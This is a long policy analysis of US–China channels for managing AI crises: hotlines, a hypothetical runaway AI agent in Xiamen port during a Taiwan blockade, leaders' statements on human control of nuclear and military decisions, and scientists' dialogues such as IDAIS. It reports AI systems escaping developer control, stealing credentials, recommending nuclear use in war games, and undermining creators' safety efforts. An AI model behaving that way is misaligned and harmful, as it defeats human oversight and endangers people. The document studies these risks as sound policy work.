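China has refused or ignored crisis calls several times. Karson and Koh write that calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after the Belgrade bombing in 1999 and the aircraft collision in April 2001. President Jiang did not speak to President Clinton until about a week after the bombing. After the collision, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, waited about twelve hours for his first meeting with a senior Chinese diplomat, while Washington had no explanation from China of what had happened.

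In February 2023, soon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The refusal at least made China's position clear to Washington, which had been left to guess in 2001.

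In all three cases the equipment seems to have worked. Beijing may have stayed silent to show anger, or because Chinese officials could not speak until their leaders had agreed on what had happened and what to say about it. Both were probably true in 2001. Officials who are waiting for instructions may answer after half a day, and clearer procedures agreed beforehand could shorten that wait, but they would do little if a government is refusing to talk.

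Even if China's defence minister answers a call, he probably cannot order a naval squadron to hold back. He mainly handles military diplomacy, while the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi, commands the forces. The minister can take a message, but he may not want to bring Xi an American explanation. A warning about AI would also have to be passed to a specialist, because none of the existing lines has one at the receiving end who could judge how bad the problem is.

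The last difficulty is that the other side may not believe the message. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to tell him that no US attack was coming, because American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared one. Li took the call and no crisis followed. The two men already knew each other, which must have helped. But a government planning a surprise attack would have good reason to give the same assurance. Members of Congress also accused Milley of going behind the president's back, and he replied that civilian officials at the Pentagon knew about the call.

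People believe a message more easily if they can check it. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the Moscow hotline to explain why American carrier aircraft were flying towards the area, and the crews of nearby Soviet ships could see where the aircraft went.

### What Washington and Beijing think a line is for

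American officials generally treat crisis lines as protection against accidents. Ships and aircraft from both countries will keep meeting near Taiwan however bad relations get, so these officials think the lines should stay open and that refusing a call in a crisis is reckless.

Many Chinese officials and scholars think the danger comes from American forces operating close to China, and that a reliable line would make those operations safer and therefore more frequent. A common comparison is giving a seat belt to a speeding driver. Leaving calls unanswered is therefore useful to Beijing if it wants American captains to be nervous. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, China's then defence minister, Li Shangfu, said that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and military aircraft to stay away.

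Beijing's silence does not seem to have deterred the United States, which kept flying reconnaissance missions near China after 2001 and kept sending ships through the Taiwan Strait after 2023. A better line might have led it to operate even more boldly, since people do sometimes take more risks when they feel protected, but there is no way to tell. Beijing has also accepted part of the risk it complains about, because a collision could kill its own pilots and sailors too.

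The Chinese objection should be weaker for AI, since both countries have companies that could lose control of a model, but it still partly applies. If a phone call can excuse an intrusion as an accident, American companies might test their agents less carefully, and American spies might describe an operation as a test that went wrong. Beijing would want a way to tell accidents from deliberate operations before it treated such calls as reassuring.

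Beijing may also be softening. After the May summit, Xi called for making good use of "political-diplomatic and military communication channels", which Karson and Koh read as a possible positive sign. However, relations were good that month, and all the refusals came during periods of tension.

### A port during a blockade

In this invented case, China has been blockading Taiwan for ten days and nobody has fired a shot. At Xiamen, a Chinese port across the strait from Taiwan, the cranes stop and the container-tracking database fills with false entries. Chinese engineers find an AI agent moving through the network. The agent is running partly on servers rented from an American cloud company.

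Beijing has several possible explanations. The US military or Taiwanese hackers might have launched the agent to hamper the blockade. Criminals could be running a stolen model. An American developer might have lost control of an agent during a security test, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face case. Suppose the last explanation is true and Washington knows it within three hours.

If somebody answers the AI incident channel, an American specialist can pass on facts that Chinese engineers can check against their own records, such as the addresses of the servers, the flaw the agent used to get in and the passwords it has stolen. The specialist can also give the minute when the cloud company will shut down the servers. If the activity stops then, the port can start to recover, and Beijing will know that at least part of the message was accurate. Each government would also know that the other was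 treating the event as a technical problem, which might delay any retaliation by a few hours.

The two sides cannot use the line to settle who meant what. Under Karson and Koh's design they wouldn't even discuss it, because the design excludes attribution. That rule makes sense in peacetime, when it keeps technical staff from getting stuck in an argument about blame. During a blockade, however, Beijing most wants to know who is to blame. The design's scope creates a similar problem, because the channel covers accidents but not clear attacks by a government, and at this point the two governments disagree about which has happened.

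Beijing would have good reasons to suspect a trick, because a deliberate attacker would also call to deny responsibility. The Americans might ask which systems had failed in order to measure the damage, and any software fix they offered might contain a backdoor. Shutting down the agent on schedule could also raise suspicion, because it would suggest that Washington may have been controlling the agent all along.

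A denial alone is weak evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Beijing starts out thinking it equally likely that Washington did or did not launch the agent. An innocent Washington would call with a denial perhaps 80% of the time and a guilty one perhaps 60%, since a false denial requires it to give up little. After the call, the chance that Washington is innocent is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. Now suppose Washington also hands over everything needed to remove the agent. An innocent government might do both 70% of the time, and a guilty one only 20%, because it would be giving up its own weapon. The chance of innocence is then 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or about 78%. The numbers are invented, but the general point holds that the caller has to back up its denial with something a guilty government would be reluctant to do.

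That could be hard for Washington too, because Xiamen might be supplying the blockade. Some American officers would be glad to see Xiamen closed and would ask why the State Department was helping to reopen it. An honest warning therefore needs support within hours from top leaders in both Washington and Beijing. The channel seems most likely to help early in Stage 1, while each government still thinks the other might want to avoid a fight. Once ships are firing at each other in Stage 2, most cyber incidents would be attacks, so a call about an accident would be much harder to believe.

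### Hardened lines with more than two parties

Some experts want a line that would survive a war. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, is working on CATALINK, which it describes as a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict or stopping it from escalating. A simple device would send encrypted text over several kinds of radio and satellite link, so leaders would not depend on the public internet. Open designs would let each government check the device for hidden weaknesses. No government appears to have adopted it.

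Text has some advantages over a phone call. Interpreters have time to get the words right, and leaders can show the message to advisers before they reply. AI has also made voices easy to imitate, so a call that sounds like the US defense secretary is weaker evidence of who is speaking than it was in 2001. Encryption can let the recipient check that a message came from the right terminal, but not that it is true.

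Including third countries in an alert line could make each side's account of an incident easier to believe. If the agent in Xiamen had also been running on servers in Singapore, officials there could have confirmed from their own records when it started and what it did, giving Beijing evidence that Washington didn't control. Third countries could also relay messages if the two governments refused to speak directly.

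However, every additional member has to agree to the rules, and any of them could leak an embarrassing message. Karson and Koh prefer a line between just the two countries for roughly these reasons. The Trump administration would probably be wary too. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded to the September agreement by writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". CATALINK would only handle communications, but an international network with shared rules might look too much like what he opposes. Beijing wants the UN to have a larger role in AI and might find CATALINK easier to accept.

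The larger objection is that CATALINK would strengthen the physical connection, the support least likely to fail early. Cable damage would hardly affect calls between Washington and Beijing in Stage 1, and the calls of 1999, 2001 and 2023 seem to have failed because Chinese officials didn't want to talk or weren't allowed to. A hardened system would be most valuable in Stage 3, if both leaders wanted to stop the fighting and had few other ways to say so. For the first weeks of a crisis, a staffed desk in each capital would probably do more good and cost much less. IST's own staff seem to recognise the human side of the problem. After the September summit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking".

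## Leaders' statements on human control of weapons

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Two years later, after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent described an understanding about military decisions in general.

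A country can keep a promise about how it will run its own forces without a reply from the other side, whereas an alert line is useless if nobody answers it. But the promise can also stop having any effect without the other side finding out.

### One sentence, several versions

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) reports that in Lima the two presidents "affirmed" the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It adds that they want to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". This is the American account of the meeting, and the presidents did not sign a joint text.

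China's main readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same words about nuclear weapons, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. It omits the sentence on military AI. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* points out that the nuclear line comes last in the main body, which may reflect Chinese reluctance.

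Less than four hours later, however, the ministry published *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), in which the presidents "affirmed" the need and also urged caution on military AI. The earlier omission therefore looks more like editing than disagreement. A short Xinhua news item, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), has the wording "human control, instead of AI". The other versions put the nuclear sentence in a paragraph about AI, but the sentence itself doesn't name AI as the alternative to human control.

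These are small differences. Both governments published the same core promise on the same weekend, which is more than they did after Shenzhen.

### A year of asking

The United States had wanted this agreement a year earlier, when Biden and Xi met in Woodside. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* reports that the Americans hoped for a commitment on AI in nuclear command, or at least formal talks about it, and got neither. Sullivan was to keep discussing the issue with Foreign Minister Wang Yi.

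Lawfare suggests that Beijing may have seen little value in the offer because the United States had already made the same promise on its own in 2022. People also tend to think less of a proposal when it comes from a rival. Other countries also had doubts. The United States included a similar clause in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it by November so that it would not stop other states from joining.

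American officials kept publicly asking China to declare that AI would never control its nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department said the United States "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms*. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reports that about 60 of the roughly 100 countries at a summit on military AI in Seoul that September endorsed a non-binding text on human control of nuclear weapons, but China did not sign it. Two months later, in Lima, Xi agreed to the sentence on human control.

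When a reporter asked Sullivan whether China's position had moved, he said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now. Beijing may have agreed partly because the Lima sentence promised less. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Seoul text called for human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. Private experts had also worked on the subject in Track 2 dialogues. CEPA's *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Götterdämmerung* inferred from Sullivan's briefing that officials had held much more detailed talks than outsiders had guessed, even though Beijing had suspended the formal nuclear talks that July.

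### What the sentence leaves out

In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack to his superiors. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) uses the case to argue for keeping humans in control. But Petrov's job was to assess warnings, and he had no power to launch weapons. A government could give that job to software and still keep the promise made in Lima, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

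Using nuclear weapons involves several steps before and after the decision itself. The table compares the Lima sentence with American policy as the Biden administration worded it in 2022, when it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. The classifications are partly a matter of interpretation.

| Step | Lima statement | US policy |
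|---|---|---|
| Sensors and software detect a possible attack | Not covered | A human in the loop, if the step is critical to informing the president |
| Software assesses the attack and recommends a response | Not covered | The same |
| The leader decides | Covered | Covered |
| The order travels to the forces | Not clearly covered | Covered if critical to carrying out the decision |
| Crews launch the weapons | Not clearly covered | Covered |

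Neither policy bans AI at any of these steps. Under the Lima sentence, a leader could follow a machine's advice every time, as long as a person formally made the decision. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) notes that AI models tended to suggest using nuclear weapons in war games, and that one wrote "We have it! Let's use it".

Press accounts sometimes describe a much broader promise. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes an accord to keep AI out of the "command and control" of nuclear weapons, which would include warning and communications. Sun Chenghao of CISS at Tsinghua calls such a total ban unrealistic, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

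The statement is not legally binding. It has no end date, no method of inspection and no committee to settle what "human control" means. Inspection would be very hard to add, because software that recommends a launch can look exactly like software that orders one, and neither country would show the other its launch systems.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent announced the second understanding on television on November 20, 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne, his description of it varied during the interview. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He also said that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

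The first version is very broad. It would cover a missile-defence system that fires at an incoming rocket, where a person may have only seconds to act. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and did not require a person to approve every shot. The version about major operations is easier to keep, but armies already seldom launch a major operation without human involvement.

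According to the Chinese readout from Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout doesn't record Trump agreeing or mention military decisions. In his only recorded remark on the subject, Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. Xi had already used the phrase at the White House in September, as the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) shows.

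The presidents may have agreed on exactly what Bessent described, and Beijing may have chosen not to publish it. China hasn't publicly contradicted him, as far as is known, but it hasn't publicly accepted his wording either, so Washington would have trouble holding Beijing to it later. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

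If an unmanned Chinese boat fired on an American destroyer during a blockade of Taiwan, Washington might say that no person approved the shot and that China had broken its promise. Beijing could answer that the AI was under human control because an officer was watching the boat and could have recalled it. It could also say that one shot was not a major operation. The Pentagon distinguishes a human "in the loop", who must select and authorise the target, from a human "on the loop", who can only step in to stop the attack. Bessent's remarks and Xi's phrase are both vague enough to fit either arrangement.

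The narrower nuclear promise from Lima is the firmer of the two because it concerns a single, rare decision and both governments put it in writing.

### Why nobody needs to cancel a promise

A standing promise needs only one of the five supports, permission, which here means that neither leader withdraws it. It involves no meetings that Beijing could cancel, as it did to punish Washington in August 2022.

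A government that withdrew its statement supporting human control of nuclear weapons would also gain little of the leverage it gets from cancelling talks. It would mostly alarm its own citizens and friendly countries.

An older nuclear promise has already survived a war. On January 3, 2022, the leaders of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated a line from 1985, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use. The United States broke off its strategic stability talks with Russia, but no government renounced the line, and the American, Chinese and Russian presidents reaffirmed it in Shenzhen in the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026).

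The statements lasted much longer than the talks. They don't seem to have stopped Russia from making nuclear threats, though, and the United States was not itself fighting Russia. The case is good evidence that leaders rarely bother to withdraw such statements during a war, but not that the statements restrain them.

The change of US administration tested the Lima statement, though less severely than a war would. Sullivan said he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry it forward. The Geneva talks then lapsed, but the Trump administration kept the American policy behind the statement, and Xi kept talking about human control.

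In Stage 3, a government that feared a strike on its capital might openly break the promise to deter one. If the enemy believed that retaliation would be automatic, it would expect to gain nothing by killing the leadership. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for roughly this situation. China might be more tempted than the United States because it has far fewer nuclear weapons and more reason to fear losing them in a first strike. This is speculation, and bluffing about automatic retaliation would be very dangerous.

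### How a promise can fail unseen

The simplest failure is a secret breach. If a military let software start a launch sequence, only a few people would know, and they would have strong reasons to keep quiet. An engineer could also cause a breach by accident, by connecting a new warning system to an old launch procedure in a way that removed a human check nobody had written down.

A government can also keep the wording of the promise while changing what it means. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive much sooner. A president woken at night might have a few minutes to accept or reject a machine's advice, with no time to examine it. The president would still make the decision but have very little control over it. In a worse case, a leader could approve in advance the conditions under which a system would fire,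 then claim that a human had decided because a human had turned it on.

The Shenzhen understanding would face this pressure much earlier. In Stage 2, each side would try to jam the links between the other's drones and their operators. A drone that has lost its link can return to base, crash or choose its own target. Commanders who are losing a battle would want the last option, and could describe it as a small adjustment within an operation that a human had already approved. The Shenzhen understanding could therefore become meaningless within days of the first shots, while the nuclear promise might still hold.

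A war could also end contact between the officials who can explain what the Lima sentence meant. If American satellite images showed Chinese missile crews following an unfamiliar routine, an official who had negotiated the sentence could ask a Chinese counterpart whether the command system had changed. If those officials had stopped talking, analysts would have to guess, and in wartime they would probably assume the worst.

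Much of this contact is already missing. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, found no agreed definitions of how militaries may use AI in nuclear operations, and found that the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to apply or enforce the principle of human control. Bessent has spoken of keeping human judgment in command of AI, so the SI Dialogue could take this up, but it is not known to have done so.

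### Rules at home

Some of the strongest supports for human control of weapons don't depend on the other country. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Under that principle, a person has to act for a launch to happen, and merely failing to stop a machine isn't enough.

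GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that the Biden administration had also written a prohibition into a national security memo in October 2024. In May 2026 the Trump administration told a Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty review conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases". Two administrations with very different views on AI have kept the same rule, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on good relations with Beijing.

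The American rules are limited because the clause in the defence act is a statement of policy that uses the word "should", and because a president can rewrite the executive branch's own documents. But a war with China would not repeal any of these rules, and an officer who objected to an automatic launch system could cite the law.

China's public position is less detailed. In a November 2025 white paper quoted by the Arms Control Association, Beijing called it essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that weapons remain under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The paper is policy rather than law, and outsiders cannot see what orders the missile force has received. Its reasoning is still reassuring, because a leadership that worries about unauthorised launches has its own motive for keeping machines out of launch decisions, whatever it thinks of Washington.

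Self-interest may be the best support for human control in both countries. Neither Trump nor Xi is likely to want a computer to take over his most important power. Each government could strengthen this support on its own. The day before the Shenzhen summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) proposed that each country conduct regular "fail-safe" reviews of how AI could endanger its own nuclear weapons. These reviews could continue during a war because they need no cooperation from the enemy, though overworked staff might postpone them.

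### Whether the statements matter

If self-interest already keeps humans in control of nuclear weapons, the Lima statement may have changed nothing, because the two presidents would have promised not to do something that neither had planned to do. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI. A year earlier, the former US official Joe Wang had predicted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit".

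Beijing resisted for at least a year, which supporters can cite as evidence that the sentence matters, since a government doesn't usually hesitate that long over an empty one. But the resistance doesn't show that China wanted to automate anything. It may have held back because it distrusted the Americans or hoped to get something in return, as Lawfare's explanation implies.

Sullivan defended the agreement by saying "you need to start somewhere", and later called it "a breaking of the seal". He was less worried about an imminent handover of control to AI than about two nuclear powers that could agree on almost nothing about AI. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, industry insiders have advised the Trump administration to seek similarly narrow deals. Sun wants to build on the statement by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out detailed methods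 for assessing and controlling the risks.

Other governments have so far built little on the Lima statement. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty now have some position in favour of human control, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. However, the American, British and French commitments came before Lima, so they did not result from it. The Shenzhen understanding appears to extend human control from nuclear weapons to other military decisions, but Beijing hasn't confirmed that extension.

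The three-way summit in Shenzhen was an obvious chance to do more. The Nuclear Threat Initiative had asked for a shared commitment to human control and for senior channels on AI and nuclear risk. The United States and China had already agreed on the principle, and Russia had told the treaty conference that human judgment plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces. The three presidents could easily have added a sentence on human control to their declaration, but it doesn't mention AI. Croucher notes that the nuclear dialogue it promises has no date, venue or agenda.

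The sceptics are probably right about 2024, when both governments gave up almost nothing by making the promise, but it could matter more later. As missiles get faster and AI gets better at reading warning data, some general will argue that a human is now the slowest and least reliable part of the system. Opponents could then cite the public promise and, in the United States, a law. This benefit is modest, but it doesn't depend on Washington being able to reach Beijing.

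## Meetings of scientists, joint research and published work

American and Chinese presidents have agreed on only a few sentences about AI. Since 2023, scientists from the two countries have signed five much longer statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private meetings of senior researchers. The scientists can't bind any government, but they have described dangers and remedies in more detail than officials have in public. Thousands of other researchers in the two countries have looser contact, by writing papers together, going to the same conferences or using each other's software.

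### Five meetings since 2023

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang founded IDAIS. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. The four scientists wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and help prevent the worst outcomes, including human extinction, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

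The table lists all five meetings. The first four entries come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, and the last from Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Place and date | Who took part, besides the founders | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Scientists from the US, China, Britain, Canada and Europe | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
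| Beijing, March 10–11, 2024 | Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton; the heads of Chinese AI companies Zhipu and RealAI | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 5–8, 2024 | Hinton; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland | Emergency preparedness agreements, safety guarantees from developers, and research on checking their claims |
| Shanghai, July 22–25, 2025 | Hinton; Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety tests by developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
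| London, April 17–19, 2026 | Other AI scientists and governance experts | Joint efforts to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Safe AI Forum (SAIF), an American non-profit, organises the meetings. It started in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, another AI safety non-profit, and was fully independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

Public records list about $2.7 million in grants to SAIF and IDAIS. The American grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 (*Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses*). Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype, gave $1.08 million in 2024 (Survival and Flourishing Fund grant list). The Packard Foundation in California gave $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 (*SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*). Some of this money pays for SAIF's other work, such as research.

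IDAIS has three donors, so it could probably carry on after losing one, unlike the old US–China nuclear dialogue, which stopped when its one main funder left. But all three donors pay the same American charity, so a new sanctions rule or a hostile congressional inquiry could hold up all of the money at once.

### The red lines agreed in Beijing

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the scientists who met in Beijing proposed that no AI system should:

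- be able to copy or improve itself without a human's explicit approval and help, which also rules out building a new system of similar ability;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
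- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

Three of the five lines concern what a system is able to do, even if it never does it. A model that could carry out a ruinous cyberattack on its own would cross the fourth line without ever attacking anyone. The fifth line protects the others, because a system that can fool its testers could cross any of them unnoticed.

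To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Countries would have to pass an international audit of their AI rules to keep access to global markets, and developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. No international system of this kind exists. The signatories also asked companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

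The Beijing statement evidently didn't stop AI developers from building systems that seem to have reached at least two of its lines. In Shanghai in 2025, many of the same scientists wrote that some systems already had the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". By the London meeting in 2026, they believed leading models could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

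It may have been more useful as a shared vocabulary, which the nuclear dialogue took years to develop. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS, for instance, wants the two governments to agree on "red lines", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But diplomats used the phrase long before IDAIS, and Beijing also uses it about Taiwan, so Sun may not have got it from the scientists.

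It is also hard to tell whether the London statement influenced the governments. Its signatories asked the US and China in particular to recognise a common threat from non-state actors, and a month later Treasury Secretary Bessent named the same threat as a subject for the new government talks. The signatories and Bessent were probably both reacting to the same powerful models. IDAIS participants are unusually worried about AI risk, so their agreement is weak evidence of what officials or companies in either country would accept.

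### From invitation to signature

In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, SAIF's chief executive, Fynn Heide, took a delegation to Tsinghua University to discuss AI safety with Yao and others. The university does not say whether they discussed the meeting, but organisers often sound out important guests in person. The visitors needed visas and flights for the trip, and their hosts needed at least tacit permission to receive them.

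SAIF and its British co-host, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, needed money for the event and probably for many guests' flights. The Chinese guests needed British visas and their employers' consent, and some may also have needed the new official approvals for foreign travel.

The participants spent three days at the Royal Society discussing and drafting, both of which have to be legally permitted. SAIF is a US charity, as Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* confirms, so it has to follow American sanctions even in London. If Washington put full blocking sanctions on Tsinghua, SAIF would probably need a licence to draft a new statement with Yao. The Chinese scientists had to judge how much they could say about their own laboratories' models without breaking China's secrecy law.

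Scientists again need permission to sign the statement, because signatures are public and an employer can punish someone for signing. Publishing it in both countries requires a working line of communication between them and, in China, an institution willing to post it. Tsinghua published the full Chinese and English texts on May 27, more than five weeks after the meeting ended (Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026)).

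After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* lists Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, among the executives in Beijing. Tsinghua's accounts of the London meeting don't mention a similar presentation. Holding a meeting outside China may give the scientists less access to officials in Beijing.

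During a blockade, the Chinese guests would probably lose permission to travel first, and the Western donors would probably become unwilling to pay soon after. Scientists could still do the drafting online. The gaps between meetings have ranged from about four months to more than ten, so a short blockade could begin and end without anyone having to cancel a meeting.

### Who the Chinese signatories work for

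Fifteen of the 32 people who signed the Shanghai statement were based in China, going by the posts they listed. Eleven of those 15 worked for state universities or institutes, with five at Tsinghua and two each at Fudan University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under China's industry ministry. The other four were Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the founders or heads of StepFun, RealAI and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

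Beijing could therefore probably stop IDAIS with a few phone calls to university leaders, without banning it. The Chinese scientists might tell their foreign colleagues that they were busy. Most American signatories work for universities or non-profits and don't need Washington's approval to attend a meeting.

So far, Chinese officials have encouraged the meetings. The Shanghai scientists signed their statement on the sidelines of the World AI Conference, a large event that the Chinese government sponsors, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. On July 24, while IDAIS was meeting in the city, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, received Hinton and other experts attending the conference. The Shanghai Municipal Government published a photograph in *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). Such attention probably reassures young researchers that it is safe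 to attend. Officials would be much less likely to give it during a blockade, and its absence would suggest to researchers that attending was unsafe.

IDAIS also gets more Chinese signatories when it meets in China:

| Meeting | Signatories | Based in China, by listed post |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | 19 | 4 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 13 |
| Venice, 2024 | 31 | 11 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 |

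People from Chinese companies were especially likely to sign when IDAIS met in China. The Beijing signatories included Zhipu's chief executive and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In Venice, the only signatory with a post at a Chinese AI developer was Zhipu's chief scientist, who is also a professor at Tsinghua. Beijing has since tightened its rules on foreign travel for AI staff. If Americans stopped going to China in Stage 1, IDAIS could still meet in Europe or Singapore, but probably with fewer of the people who build Chinese models.

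### Papers written together

Joint research involves far more people than IDAIS does. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of AI publications co-written by American and Chinese researchers had roughly quadrupled since 2010. There were about two and a half times as many as for Britain and China, the next pair of countries. But the US–China number grew by only about 2% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest rate of that period.

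Joint work makes up a small share of the papers at the largest conferences. The magazine Wired went through the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS in 2025 and found 141, or about 3%, with authors at institutions in both countries. The share was similar in 2024. These counts can exaggerate contact, since one person with a job in each country can make a paper look like a collaboration.

Few of the joint papers are likely to be about safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research from 2017 to 2022. At that rate, the 141 joint papers would include about three on safety. The true number may well be several times higher, because interest in safety has grown since then, but it would still be small.

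Two co-authors who already know each other can write a paper without travelling or asking a foundation for money. They still need a way to communicate, their employers' permission and some confidence that sharing unpublished code is legal. Joint research could therefore outlast conferences in Stage 1. But many of these partnerships grew out of a Chinese student's time at an American university, after which the student kept in touch with a supervisor. If visas stopped, existing teams could continue for a while, but fewer new ones would form.

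The US–China science and technology agreement does little to protect this work. The two governments first signed it in 1979, let it lapse in August 2024 and renewed it that December for five years in a narrower form. The renewed agreement covers basic research, and the State Department said it would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. The agreement also covers only cooperation between government agencies, so university researchers in the two countries have never needed it to write papers together.

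If either government cancelled the agreement during a blockade, AI researchers would lose almost nothing directly. The harm would come from how universities reacted. An American dean already worried about links with China might tell staff to stop joint projects, even though no law required it.

### How a legal worry reaches scientists

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of American technology to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body based in New York, publishes many of the leading computing journals. Its lawyers had to decide whether Huawei's engineers could still review papers before publication.

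IEEE told its journal editors to stop using Huawei employees as reviewers. US export rules barred Huawei's staff from certain activities that are "not generally open to the public", and IEEE thought these included parts of peer review, according to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts*. Reviewers see a paper while it is still confidential, so the protection that American law gives to published work doesn't clearly cover peer review.

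IEEE confirmed its restriction on Huawei reviewers on Wednesday, May 29. The next day, the China Computer Federation announced that it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division (SiliconIndia, *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*). The US government clarified the rules on Friday, and by Sunday IEEE's president was telling members that IEEE had lifted the restriction (Moura, 2019, *A message from the IEEE President*). In a later account in IEEE Spectrum, the president apologised for any miscommunication and said that IEEE had never imposed a total ban on Huawei's employees.

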